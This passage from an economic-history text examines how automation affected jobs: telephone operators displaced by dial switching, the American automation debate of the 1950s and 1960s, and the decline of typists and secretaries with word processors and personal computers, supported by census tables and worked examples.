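The telephone exchange comes closer than the coal mine to the clean case that Kaplan could not find, because a machine took over a single task in a single occupation, on a date that the local newspaper printed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined the subject early in the Depression in *Dial telephone and unemployment* (1932), and economists have since returned to it with far better records.

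In a manual exchange, a caller told an operator the number, and the operator connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The work became harder as the network grew, because each new subscriber could call every existing one. By 1920 AT&T, which ran most American telephones, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. The company hired no Black operators until after 1940, and nearly all its operators were young white women born in the United States. The job paid better than most others open to them, but it was tiring, and as many as 40 per cent left in a year. Perhaps one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

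Inventors had built an automatic exchange by the early 1890s. Turning a dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved switches to connect the call. AT&T began to recommend it for large cities only in 1917, and its last manual exchange stayed in use until 1978. In a separate study of this delay, Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators' work was connected to almost everything else the company did, so AT&T had to reorganise the business around the new switches before it could use them. The switches also paid for themselves only in larger markets.

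AT&T's engineers forecast in the 1910s that the dial would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent. Applying that percentage to the national total would have given a badly wrong estimate of how many operators would remain. The figures in this table come from census records that Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compiled in *Answering the Call of Automation* and from AT&T's count of dial telephones.

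| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T telephones with a dial | 0% | under 5% | 32% | 60% |
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Operators at other firms' switchboards | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
| Telephone-industry operators who were white American-born women aged 16–25 | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |

The number of operators kept rising through the 1920s because people were making more calls, and long-distance calls still needed an operator. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, AT&T had more than 350,000 operators at the peak in the late 1940s, although a company count may not match the census. The occupation survived for another generation, but it largely stopped taking in young women, which the bottom row shows much more clearly than the totals.

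### Young women looking for a first job

AT&T's regional companies switched to dialling one city at a time, and similar towns often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a mill town ten miles away, followed in March 1939. Engineers made each change in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the old switchboard and connecting the new equipment.

Feigenbaum and Gross used these gaps as a natural experiment. They dated the switch in each city from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and took employment from every census between 1910 and 1940. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They compared how young women's work changed after a city switched with how it changed over the same years in cities that still had manual exchanges. Larger cities tended to switch first, so they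 allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. Employment in both groups had followed similar trends before the switch, which makes the comparison more believable.

The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. These jobs had made up nearly 2 per cent of young women's employment, yet the share of young women in work barely changed, by an estimated 0.03 of a percentage point. The margin of error is wide enough that a fall of 0.66 of a point, as large as the loss of operator jobs, is unlikely but not impossible.

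Young women worked in restaurants and offices instead. The share of employed young women who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share who were typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties more often went into offices, and teenagers more often waited at tables. The typical pay of the occupations they entered was about 1 per cent lower overall and 2 per cent lower for teenagers.

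It is harder to establish why employers had work for these young women. Cheaper calls cannot be the reason, because telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dialling. Dialling also saved little time, less than an hour and a half a year for the average business telephone. The young women did not push other groups out of these occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, although their wage data are too rough to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

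Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the extra typing and secretarial jobs appeared in local industries that had never employed such workers. For example, a doctor who had lost every good applicant to the exchange could now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Their explanation fits the evidence, but they reached it partly by ruling out others, and they did not find the same pattern in restaurants.

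The recovery also depended on where a woman lived. In the cities hit hardest in the first years of the Depression, young women's employment did fall after the switch, and it fell further where the local slump was worse. It also recovered less well in manufacturing towns, where most employers wanted men. The two sides of the 1930s debate had treated machines and weak spending as rival explanations for unemployment, but here the two combined. The switch did little harm to school-leavers in growing towns but left some without work in depressed ones.

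### Women already at the switchboard

The Women's Bureau, a federal agency, surveyed 78 operators who had lost their jobs and published the results in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities, and 33 had found jobs in other industries, including ten in shops and eight in offices. The other 27, more than a third, were in neither group. Many of the women who found work had been unemployed for a time and now earned less. The survey covered only two cities in very bad economic years, so we can't tell from it how typical these women were.

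A larger group was difficult to follow from one census to the next because women usually changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 operators over ten years by using family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They compared them with operators in cities that had not switched and with working neighbours of similar age and background.

Most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Among those whose city switched to dial service, the chance of still being an operator a decade later was 8 percentage points lower, or about a third. Few found another job with the telephone company or at a private switchboard. Those still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than the ones held by similar operators in cities without dial service. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a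 lower-paying occupation.

Operators over 25, who had stayed long enough to make a career of the work, lost the most. Ten years after the census that recorded them as operators, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Newspapers sometimes reported that displaced operators were leaving to get married, but Feigenbaum and Gross found at most a slight rise in marriage among the older women and none among the younger ones.

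A 14-year-old girl whose town switched to dialling could expect to find work when she left school, though it might be in a restaurant instead of at an exchange. A 30-year-old operator had a harder time, because hardly any other employer needed her skills and new office jobs mostly went to younger women. Those younger women counted towards the town's employment rate, so it could recover fully even if she never worked again.

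## The American automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s

"Automation" was a new word after the Second World War. The management theorist John Diebold made it familiar with a 1952 book of that title. Zócalo Public Square's *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder* recounts that he applied it to office computers as well as factories. In a narrower sense, the word meant using machines that measure the results of their own work and correct them, as a thermostat does. Such machines were old. Chicago Booth Review's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, an economist's reply to the alarm, lists the governors on steam engines and a pressure cooker of 1680, and notes that cooks still had jobs. The newer idea was to let computers run whole systems of these machines, which the writer Donald Michael called "cybernation".

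The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", a passage quoted in The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic became briefly famous in 1963. In *Statues of Daedalus* (1965), Michael Harrington, who had written a well-known book on American poverty, reported that ten men could make as many engine blocks as 400 had made in 1954, and that two workers could make a thousand radios a day, a job that had recently taken 200.

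These stories worried people more because work was already hard to find. Unemployment jumped from 4.3 per cent in 1957 to 6.8 per cent in 1958 and stayed above 5 per cent until 1965. After each recession it settled at a higher level than before, and many people blamed machines.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. Its signers included Harrington, the chemist Linus Pauling, the student activist Tom Hayden and the car worker James Boggs. The three revolutions were in cybernation, nuclear weapons and human rights, but the memorandum was mostly about cybernation.

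The signers started from the fact that most people can buy things only because they have a job. If machines could produce almost unlimited goods with little human labor, fewer people would earn the wages to buy those goods. Displaced workers would live on small welfare payments and spend little, which would put other people out of work. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not they worked. For the transition, it also proposed public works, cheap housing and training for 100,000 extra teachers a year.

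As evidence, the committee reported that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out people who had stopped looking. It calculated that private industry had created "through its own efforts" only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, and predicted that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

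Three years of fast productivity growth was weak evidence of a new era, especially since output per hour usually rises quickly when an economy recovers from a recession. Ben Seligman, another signer, made a stronger argument in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. The industries cutting jobs, such as cars, steel and clothing, were mature, so he doubted that their sales could grow fast enough to bring the jobs back.

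The committee accepted that enough extra spending would reduce unemployment. It estimated that national output would have to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment rising, and by a further $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Its critics did much the same arithmetic but disagreed with the committee about whether a government could get spending to grow that much.

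### Herbert Simon

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, expected more from machines than most of the people who feared them. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", as quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. The American Interest dates the forecast to 1956. On either date, no such machine existed twenty years later. But Simon did not expect mass unemployment, and called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative.

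One of Simon's reasons was comparative advantage, the principle that employers gain most by using a machine where its lead over people is greatest. In his example, quoted by the sociologist Daniel Bell in The New York Review of Books, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Employers therefore use the computers for arithmetic, and stenographers become a larger share of the workforce, even though the computers are better at both jobs. In a 1960 essay about the workplace of 1985, Simon listed what people would still be relatively good at: solving unfamiliar problems, using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking over rough ground. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judges that the essay's predictions held up remarkably well.

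Comparative advantage shows that people will have something to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Simon had a separate argument about wages, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs. Competition makes the price of a product equal its cost. If a unit sells for 1 and needs *a* hours of labour and *b* of capital, with wage *w* and interest rate *r*, then:

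*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

When a better machine reduces *a* or *b* and the interest rate stays the same, *w* must rise to restore the balance. These invented figures for a product that sells for $1 show the rule and its exception.

| | Hours per unit | Capital per unit | Interest rate | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 0.2 | $0.50 | 10% | $2.25 |
| Machine halves the labour | 0.1 | $0.50 | 10% | $4.50 |
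| It also needs more capital | 0.1 | $0.65 | 10% | $2.85 |
| Capital becomes scarce | 0.1 | $0.65 | 24% | $1.94 |

Simon thought wages could fall only if demand for capital pushed interest rates up sharply. His equation treats all labour as alike and assumes that everyone finds work, so it can't be used to predict whether a displaced miner will find another job.

In a 1966 letter, Simon argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He was answering the economist Robert Heilbroner, who feared a glut of goods. Simon expected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, and believed people would find ways to spend the money.

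### The case for weak demand

Bell set out the third position in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, drawing on the economists Paul Samuelson, Robert Solow and James Tobin. If 70 million workers each produce 3 per cent more every year, the economy must create about two million jobs a year to keep employment from falling, and more for young people starting work. Bell blamed unemployment on the slow growth of the Eisenhower years.

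He found little sign of a revolution in the factories. Output per hour in manufacturing had grown by about 2.5 per cent a year since the war, and the national rate was higher in large part because of farming. A Labor Department study of 36 large industries found that computers might control production in only 14 of them over the next decade, and eight of those were already highly mechanised.

Solow tested the claim that machines were making particular people unemployable. If they were, unemployment should have become more concentrated among unskilled workers and in certain regions. He found no such change during the 1950s.

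### The 1966 commission

In August 1964, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study how automation affected jobs. Its fourteen members included Bell, Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Machines helped determine who lost a job, but how many people were unemployed, and for how long, depended largely on total demand.

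The commission found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the war and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, the growth rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission called this a substantial acceleration but not a sharp break with the past.

Like Kaplan in 1937, the commission asked whether output was growing fast enough to offset higher productivity and a larger labour force. Output grew by just 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commission calculated that growth 0.4 percentage points higher would have stopped unemployment rising. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year and unemployment fell. Because the baby-boom generation was entering work, the commission expected that growth would have to exceed 4 per cent just to keep unemployment steady, a rate the economy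 had seldom sustained.

The commission pictured jobseekers in a queue, with the workers employers most wanted at the front. When demand rises, employers hire from further back. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. This is good evidence against the idea that machines had made the least educated workers unemployable.

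The commission recommended managing demand through taxes and public spending. It called for $2 billion to fund about 500,000 public jobs for people whom employers still passed over. It also proposed fourteen years of free education, a computerised system for matching people to jobs, and help for families who needed to move.

The commission, like the Triple Revolution committee, wanted a floor under family incomes. The committee's reason was that jobs were vanishing, while the commission's was that some people could not work and the country could afford to support them. The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government pays families whose income falls below a set level. Welfare at the time typically fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned. Payments under a negative income tax could fall by less, so families would still gain from working. Estimates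 of the cost ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

The economist Wassily Leontief liked the recommendations but thought the commission had avoided the hardest question. In The New York Review of Books, he imagined a commission of horses meeting in 1907. Because horse employment had always grown until then, the horses would have forecast more growth, but no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs from the tractor. Leontief argued that if machines became better and cheaper at most work, higher demand would not solve the problem of how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

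### Employment from 1957 to 1969

Unemployment was about 5 per cent when Johnson signed the law creating the commission and 3.8 per cent when it reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The table gives annual averages from the government's household survey, for civilians aged 16 and over.

| | 1957 | 1958 | 1961 | 1963 | 1965 | 1967 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
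| People in work (millions) | 64.1 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 77.9 |
| Share of adults in work | 57.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.3% | 58.0% |

The forecast that private employers would create few jobs was badly wrong. The fall in unemployment is harder to interpret, because tax cuts in 1964 and then the Vietnam War raised demand. Most of the fall came before the war became very expensive, with the rate already close to 4 per cent at the end of 1965. The armed forces then took in several hundred thousand more men, which lowered civilian unemployment further.

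If machines had made millions of people unemployable, extra spending, whatever its source, would have brought higher prices and unfilled vacancies instead of jobs. Prices were rising faster by 1969, but employers had also hired millions of people, including many with little schooling.

It is less certain that peacetime spending would have been enough. The Triple Revolution committee had argued that military and space budgets, at about a tenth of national output, were already hiding much of the problem. Bell answered that West Germany, France and Japan had maintained full employment for ten years without a war. Woirol observed that the debates of the 1930s and the 1960s both faded when war reduced unemployment, before either side had won. The 1960s also did not test Leontief's and Simon's arguments, which concerned machines far more capable than any that existed then.

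### Miners and farm workers

Coal miners had good reason to be afraid. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, according to the introduction to the commission's report. Machines were only part of the cause. Bell blamed competition from oil and natural gas, while Zócalo Public Square lists coal among the industries where one worker came to do the work of two. Each cause made the other worse, because when sales were falling, higher output per miner could only mean fewer miners. Many miners lived in isolated places with no other large employer and had skills that few other industries wanted. The commission's chairman called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope".

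Farming lost far more people. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, as output per hour rose by 5.7 per cent a year while total farm output rose by only 1.4 per cent. Many of those who left were Black workers from the South, who reached the cities as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they might have taken. The commission wrote that too many former farm workers had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". In 1964 unemployment among non-white workers was 9.8 per cent, about twice the white rate. The commission attributed the gap to discrimination and poor schooling as well as to lost jobs.

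## Typing pools, word processors and the personal computer

Office work kept growing throughout the automation scare. In 1910 one American worker in twenty had a clerical job. By 1958 one in seven did, more than 9 million people, most of them women. Each machine that made typing faster, from the typewriter of the 1870s to the word processor of the 1970s, spread while the number of typists was rising. The number of typists fell only after the personal computer allowed other people to produce a decent letter themselves.

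Suppose an insurance manager is sending a policyholder a one-page letter and notices a wrong figure in the first draft.

### Shorthand and a typewriter

In the 1920s, a manager dictated a letter while a stenographer took it down in shorthand. She typed it with carbon paper behind the page to make a copy, brought it back for his signature, posted the original and filed the copy. To correct a wrong figure, she usually had to retype the page.

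Offices relied on stenographers and typists because writing by hand was much slower than speech. According to Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, people speak at about 150 words a minute but write by hand at about 30. A stenographer using Gregg shorthand could pass 100, but few other people could read her notes. Typing made them readable to anyone, and a fast typist also reached 100 words a minute. Typists soon replaced the copyists who had written out letters by hand. Because written records became much cheaper, firms kept far more of them, and the share of American jobs held by typists and secretaries rose from under 0.5 per cent in 1900 to 3 per cent in 1950.

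Almost all of the cost of a letter was people's time. When a stamp cost two cents, Time magazine put the cost of a letter at 14.972 cents, including 12 cents for the stenographer but nothing for the manager's time. *On Writing a Letter*, a 1950 newsletter from the Canadian bank RBC, included the manager's time and put the cost at slightly more than 40 cents.

### The typing pool

Large companies gathered typists into pools and sent them work from many managers. In the 1920s William Henry Leffingwell, who applied factory methods to offices, wanted to abolish shorthand as well. Managers would dictate onto wax cylinders, and messenger boys would carry the cylinders to a central room of typists. Supervisors could then time the typists and pay them by output.

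In an office with a typing pool, an insurance manager dictated his letters into a machine, and a woman he might never meet typed them. Nobody had to take shorthand or wait while he searched for a word, but he now had to speak clearly and catch the mistakes of a typist who knew nothing about the case. Whoever worked near him still did the filing and answered the telephone.

The pool saved money by keeping its typists busy. EDP Analyzer's *Word Processing* (1977), a report for computer managers, cited an estimate that a private secretary spent only 20 per cent of her time typing. At that rate, one full-time typist could do the typing of about five private secretaries. Many managers kept their own secretaries anyway, partly for the status. Manthorpe, in *The case of the disappearing secretary*, interviewed his mother, who trained as a secretary in Britain in the 1970s. She recalled that a secretary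 gave her boss status and gained some from him, while the "typing pool gave nothing".

### The word-processing centre

"Word processing" first meant a way of organising typists. Ulrich Steinhilper, who sold typewriters for IBM in Germany, usually gets the credit for the term, and IBM and the American trade press took it up around 1970. They had in mind a 1964 IBM typewriter that recorded every keystroke on magnetic tape, or on magnetic cards in a later model.

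The insurance manager now dictated his letter by telephone to a recording system in the word-processing centre. The operator typed it on a machine that recorded the text, and she corrected slips by backspacing and typing over them, which left a mess on the paper but not in the recorded text. She then put in a fresh sheet, and the machine typed the letter by itself at 150 words a minute or more. When the manager sent back his corrected figure, she changed only that figure and the machine retyped the letter, though she had to learn a set of special codes to control it.

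The machines were too expensive to leave idle. In 1972 the tape model sold for $7,875, and a private secretary would have used it for a fifth of the day. Promoters therefore wanted to split her job in two. A "correspondence secretary" would type all day in the centre, and an "administrative secretary" would do everything else for several managers. The promoters pointed out that the average office worker had about $2,000 of equipment, and the average factory worker $25,000. The magazine editor Walter Kleinschrod, an enthusiast, wrote that a well-supervised centre might speed up typing by 500 to 1,000 per cent.

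IBM's estimates of the cost of a letter helped make the case for word processors. An IBM employee told EDP Analyzer that the average business letter had cost $2.74 in 1965 and at least $3.80 in 1977, and would cost $6.40 by 1985. Others put the 1977 cost at $6 to $8. These figures are rough, and IBM had machines to sell. Consumer prices nearly doubled between 1965 and 1977, so by IBM's account a letter had become cheaper in real terms. He also said that the writer's time would be the most expensive part of a letter by 1985. If so, faster typing could save only a shrinking share of the total.

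Some centres worked well. Coast Federal Savings in Los Angeles opened one in 1974, planning for three typists and a supervisor. It expected to break even in the first year but estimated that it saved about $77,000. Two years later the centre had six full-time and two part-time typists, because departments kept sending it more work, including personalised advertising letters that the branches could not have managed before. EDP Analyzer described this as typical: "Work that no one has done before suddenly appears."

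In 1977, when it seemed obvious that police officers should not be typing, the police in Longview, Texas, had patrolmen dictate their reports by telephone to a typing centre. The patrolmen had been spending between half an hour and two and a half hours a day typing the reports themselves. The police chief estimated that the change gave the force 49 more hours of patrolling a day, equal to six extra officers.

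Accounts of the centres differ. At Coast Federal the typists rotated between kinds of work and delivered it themselves, and hardly anyone left. In a 1972 letter to a trade magazine, an Illinois operator who signed herself D.W. wrote that she had the lowest pay in her office, spent the day facing a wall beside a noisy machine, and had seen two-thirds of the centre's staff leave within a year. EDP Analyzer got its account of Coast Federal from the company, which had reason to be proud of its centre, and D.W. described only one office. Both accounts suggest that how a firm arranged the jobs mattered at least as much as the machine.

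Working Women, an association of American office workers, argued against the new systems in Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* (1981). It cited studies showing that word-processing equipment raised typing speeds by 50 to 150 per cent, but in 1979 typists who used screens earned on average only $7 a week more than those with ordinary typewriters. The association warned that employers would eliminate the varied, better-paid job of personal secretary and use the machines to monitor everyone else. It quoted Larry Wells, a California consultant: "What can't be automated will be done by executives and by part-time employees." His prediction that executives would do some of the work came closer to what happened to typing than most forecasts of the time.

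### A computer on every desk

Machines with screens and disks replaced the magnetic typewriters during the 1970s, but a good one still cost $10,000 or more in 1980, so most firms kept them in centres. The first personal computers were much worse at word processing. A standard Apple II showed only 40 characters on a line and had no lower-case letters. But it was cheap, and from the IBM PC of 1981 on, the software slowly caught up with the specialised machines. *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2019) reports that 46 per cent of American secretaries used a computer at work in 1984 and 77 per cent in 1989.

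Typing moved first to departmental secretaries and then, increasingly, to managers and professionals. The insurance manager now typed the letter himself, corrected the figure on the screen and printed it. By the late 1990s he might send it by email. Dictation, transcription, checking another person's typing and carrying drafts back and forth all disappeared.

Word processors were kept in shared centres and personal computers on individual desks largely because of price. Employers had to keep an $18,000 machine busy, so they brought the work to it, but they could leave a cheap one unused most of the day. Mistakes were also easy to correct, so a poor typist could produce a clean page.

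A firm can save money by having an expensive manager do a typist's work, though this may seem odd. In an invented example, the manager costs $40 an hour and the typist $15.

| | Manager dictates | Manager types |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's time | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Typist's time | 15 minutes | none |
| Cost of the letter | $9.08 | $8.00 |

The manager types slowly, but he no longer has to dictate the letter and check the typed copy. If he took 20 minutes, the letter would cost $13.33 and the firm would lose money. The firm might not notice the loss, because its budget shows the typist's wages but not the manager's extra time.

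When Manthorpe's mother came back from maternity leave in 1982, her bosses had started typing, "seemingly overnight". She worked for a company that leased computers, so they probably started sooner than others. The change took longer in most offices. In January 1989, the Christian Science Monitor quoted an office worker who said that word-processing pools were running all night, which they had not done fifteen years before.

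Computer companies had wanted to put a screen in front of every manager since the mid-1970s. Under what they called "office automation", managers would plan projects and exchange documents on networks of powerful workstations. Xerox began selling such a workstation in 1981 for $16,595, but few firms bought it, and managers could refuse to use one more easily than typists could. Managers did end up at keyboards, but about ten or fifteen years later than the companies expected.

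### What a count of typists missed

A forecaster in 1975 who knew the number of typists and how much faster a word processor made them could have estimated how many typists firms would need for the same amount of typing. A better forecaster would have allowed for more letters. Both would still have assumed that typists did the typing. Jobs equal output divided by output per worker, but for typists the formula needs one more term:

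typists = total typing × share done by typists ÷ typing per typist

A hypothetical firm has 100 typists who do all its typing. If the amount of typing triples and each typist becomes twice as fast, the firm needs 150. If managers and others then take over nine-tenths of the work, it needs 15. Salesmen and critics argued about the first two changes, which together increase the number of jobs in this example. The third change was much larger, and no one could have discovered it by studying typing speeds.

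### The 1958 report and the growth of clerical work

Paschell and Willis (1958) wrote *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers* for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to help young people choose a career. American organisations had installed about a thousand computers by then, and a large one rented for at least $25,000 a month. Paschell and Willis expected computers to displace many clerks who sorted records or operated adding and billing machines. They thought clerical employment as a whole would still grow, but more slowly, and that the effects would be small for several years.

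They expected a delay because a company needed months to decide whether to buy a computer and more months to train people. Most companies then had clerks keep using the old method alongside the new one, sometimes for a year or more. Turnover would also provide plenty of openings, because so many young women left clerical work to marry or raise children.

The report predicted more jobs for secretaries, stenographers, receptionists and messengers. *Automation report from 1958*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, cites this prediction as the point where the forecast missed the personal computer and the internet. The criticism is fair, though an 18-year-old who became a secretary on the report's advice would have been over 40 before the number of secretaries began to fall. The forecast for stenographers was weaker. Paschell and Willis argued that the number of stenographers had kept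 rising even though firms had used dictating machines for years. Like Leontief's imaginary horses, they assumed that the past trend would continue.

Clerical employment kept growing into the 1980s partly because early computers needed so many people to enter data. Operators copied paper records onto punched cards that the machines could read. Zócalo Public Square quotes a manager of the late 1950s who complained of record amounts of paperwork and "just as many clerks and just as many key-punch operators as before". Paschell and Willis noted that companies also bought computers to handle more records and produce more reports.

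Between 1960 and 1973, according to Science for the People, bank transactions grew by 8.3 per cent a year and bank employment by 4.5 per cent. From 1973 to 1976 the rates were 7.2 and 3.2 per cent. In both periods each worker handled roughly 4 per cent more transactions every year, but banks still hired because transactions were growing faster than that. Employment grew more slowly after 1973 mainly because transactions did too.

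Early computers left most office work unchanged. Firms sent payroll and billing to a separate computer department, but in 1970 people still typed letters, made carbon copies and put paper in filing cabinets, much as they had in 1920.

### Typists and secretaries since 1900

The table gives the number of typists, stenographers and secretaries in the United States, rounded to the nearest hundred thousand. The figures up to 1970 come from the census and the last one from the government's household survey.

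| | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millions | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

About 3.9 million of those counted in 1983 were secretaries and 0.9 million were typists. The number of secretaries in the same survey fell to about 2.6 million by 2000. Later figures come from a survey of employers, which defines the jobs differently. Manthorpe uses that survey to report that the number of typists and word-processor operators fell from 250,000 around 2000 to about 45,000 in recent years. The employer survey counted 1,785,430 secretaries and administrative assistants in 2023, excluding those who worked for executives, lawyers and doctors. Forked Lightning, which uses a broader definition, finds that secretaries now make up about the same share of all jobs as typists and secretaries did in 1920.

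Estimates of the share of workers in office support as a whole depend on which occupations are counted. Dillender and Forsythe estimate that it rose from under 12 per cent of employment in 1950 to nearly 17 per cent in 1980, then fell below 13 per cent by 2015. *Forked Lightning* counts fewer occupations and shows a fall from 12.7 per cent in 1980 to 6.8 per cent in 2022. Both put the peak at 1980, about thirty years after the first office computers.

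Secretaries outlasted typists because typing was a small part of a secretary's work. Kleinschrod's 1974 book on word processing quoted a finding that a secretary might spend 19 per cent of her time typing and proofreading and 2 per cent taking dictation. If managers typed their own letters, she would still have about four-fifths of her work to do, while a typist in a pool would have none.

Many secretaries kept their jobs by working for more people. Others lost theirs as shared electronic calendars, voicemail and online booking let managers do more of the remaining tasks themselves, until only senior executives had their own secretary. Some of the coordinating work moved to departments such as human resources and compliance, where, Manthorpe notes, women still do most of it. The fall in the number of secretaries therefore overstates how much administrative work disappeared.

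### Women's employment

Women were especially exposed to the loss of clerical jobs. In 1979 they held 80 per cent of these jobs, which employed 35 per cent of the 42 million American women in work. Yet the share of women aged 16 and over with a job kept rising through the 1980s and 1990s, from just under 48 per cent in 1979 to about 57 per cent in 2000. It was about 55 per cent in 2023, when roughly 75 million women were in work.

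Women were going to college in much larger numbers, and managerial, professional and technical jobs grew as clerical ones shrank. But many of the women who took these growing jobs had never been typists. Employment totals cannot show whether a 50-year-old typist who lost her job in 1990 found another, or what it paid. Manthorpe's mother moved into sales at the computer-leasing company and did well, but she was in her twenties or thirties and worked for a firm that could offer her that job.

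### What employers asked for in job advertisements

Dillender and Forsythe studied a later stage of the same process, when nearly every office already had computers and firms were adopting newer software. They used more than eight million online advertisements for office support jobs, posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. They compared advertisements for the same job title at the same firm before and after the firm began asking for particular software, such as a spreadsheet program.

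Education requirements rose substantially in the year firms began listing software in job advertisements and over the next two years, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). The advertisements also listed a wider range of tasks, including some from accounting, finance, law and management. A secretary might take over part of the work of a paralegal or a junior accountant, while managers did the typing she had once done.

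An advertisement shows what an employer wants, which may differ from what the person hired does at work. Employers could also be selective in these years, because unemployment was high after the financial crisis. Comparing firms that had adopted software with firms that had not yet done so removes some of this problem, but perhaps not all of it.

Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. Places that adopt a lot of software may be thriving for other reasons, so they predicted each area's adoption from national trends and its past mix of jobs. They measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in software adoption, roughly the gap between an average area and one well above average.

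| | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Office support employment | down about 1 percentage point |
| Pay of graduates in office support | up more than 3% |
| Pay of non-graduates in office support | no clear change |
| Share of all people in work | up 1.0 percentage point |
| Share of women in work | up 1.2 percentage points |
| Pay of graduates in other jobs | down about 1% |
| Pay of non-graduates in other jobs | down about 4% |

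Total employment rose where office support jobs fell, as it had nationally. In the later version of their paper, Dillender and Forsythe conclude that the extra employment went mainly to women with college degrees. Pay fell most in occupations filled mainly by women without degrees, probably because women who could no longer get office work were competing for those jobs. NBER's summary mentions the employment gains but leaves out the pay cuts in other jobs.

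## Forecasts of clerical jobs from the 1970s and 1980s, checked against what happened

While word-processing centres were still hiring, forecasters in France, Britain and the United States estimated how many office jobs computers would eliminate. Some listed the jobs a machine could do and subtracted them. Others modelled the whole economy, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment in each of hundreds of occupations. These forecasts covered the same kind of work and were made within about ten years of each other, so we can compare their methods as well as their numbers.

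### Warnings from France and Britain

Unemployment had been rising in most industrial countries since the mid-1970s. In *The Micro-Electronic Revolution and Its Impact on Labour and Employment*, Fischer (1989) described a widespread fear that machines would displace people faster than new jobs appeared, and for a long time. In *The Impact of Technological Change on Employment*, a review from the European Trade Union Institute, Evans (1985) asked whether technical change had shifted permanently towards saving labour.

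Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two senior French officials, gave the best-known warning in a 1978 report to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. They estimated that new computer systems would let banks and insurance companies cut staff by up to 30 per cent over ten years. They still wanted France to computerise quickly, because they expected slower firms to lose business, and therefore jobs, to foreign competitors.

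Clive Jenkins, who led a British white-collar union, and Barrie Sherman, its research director, went further in *The Collapse of Work* (1979). They forecast that Britain would lose about five million jobs over roughly 25 years, more than a fifth of the total. Like Nora and Minc, they thought that rejecting the machines would make things worse. They wanted shorter working hours and a society less centred on paid work.

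Nora and Minc estimated that machines would allow French banks to cut 30 per cent of their jobs by 1988 if the amount of banking stayed much the same. The banks came nowhere near a cut that large, because customers opened more accounts and made more payments. American banks had kept hiring in the 1960s and 1970s for the same reason.

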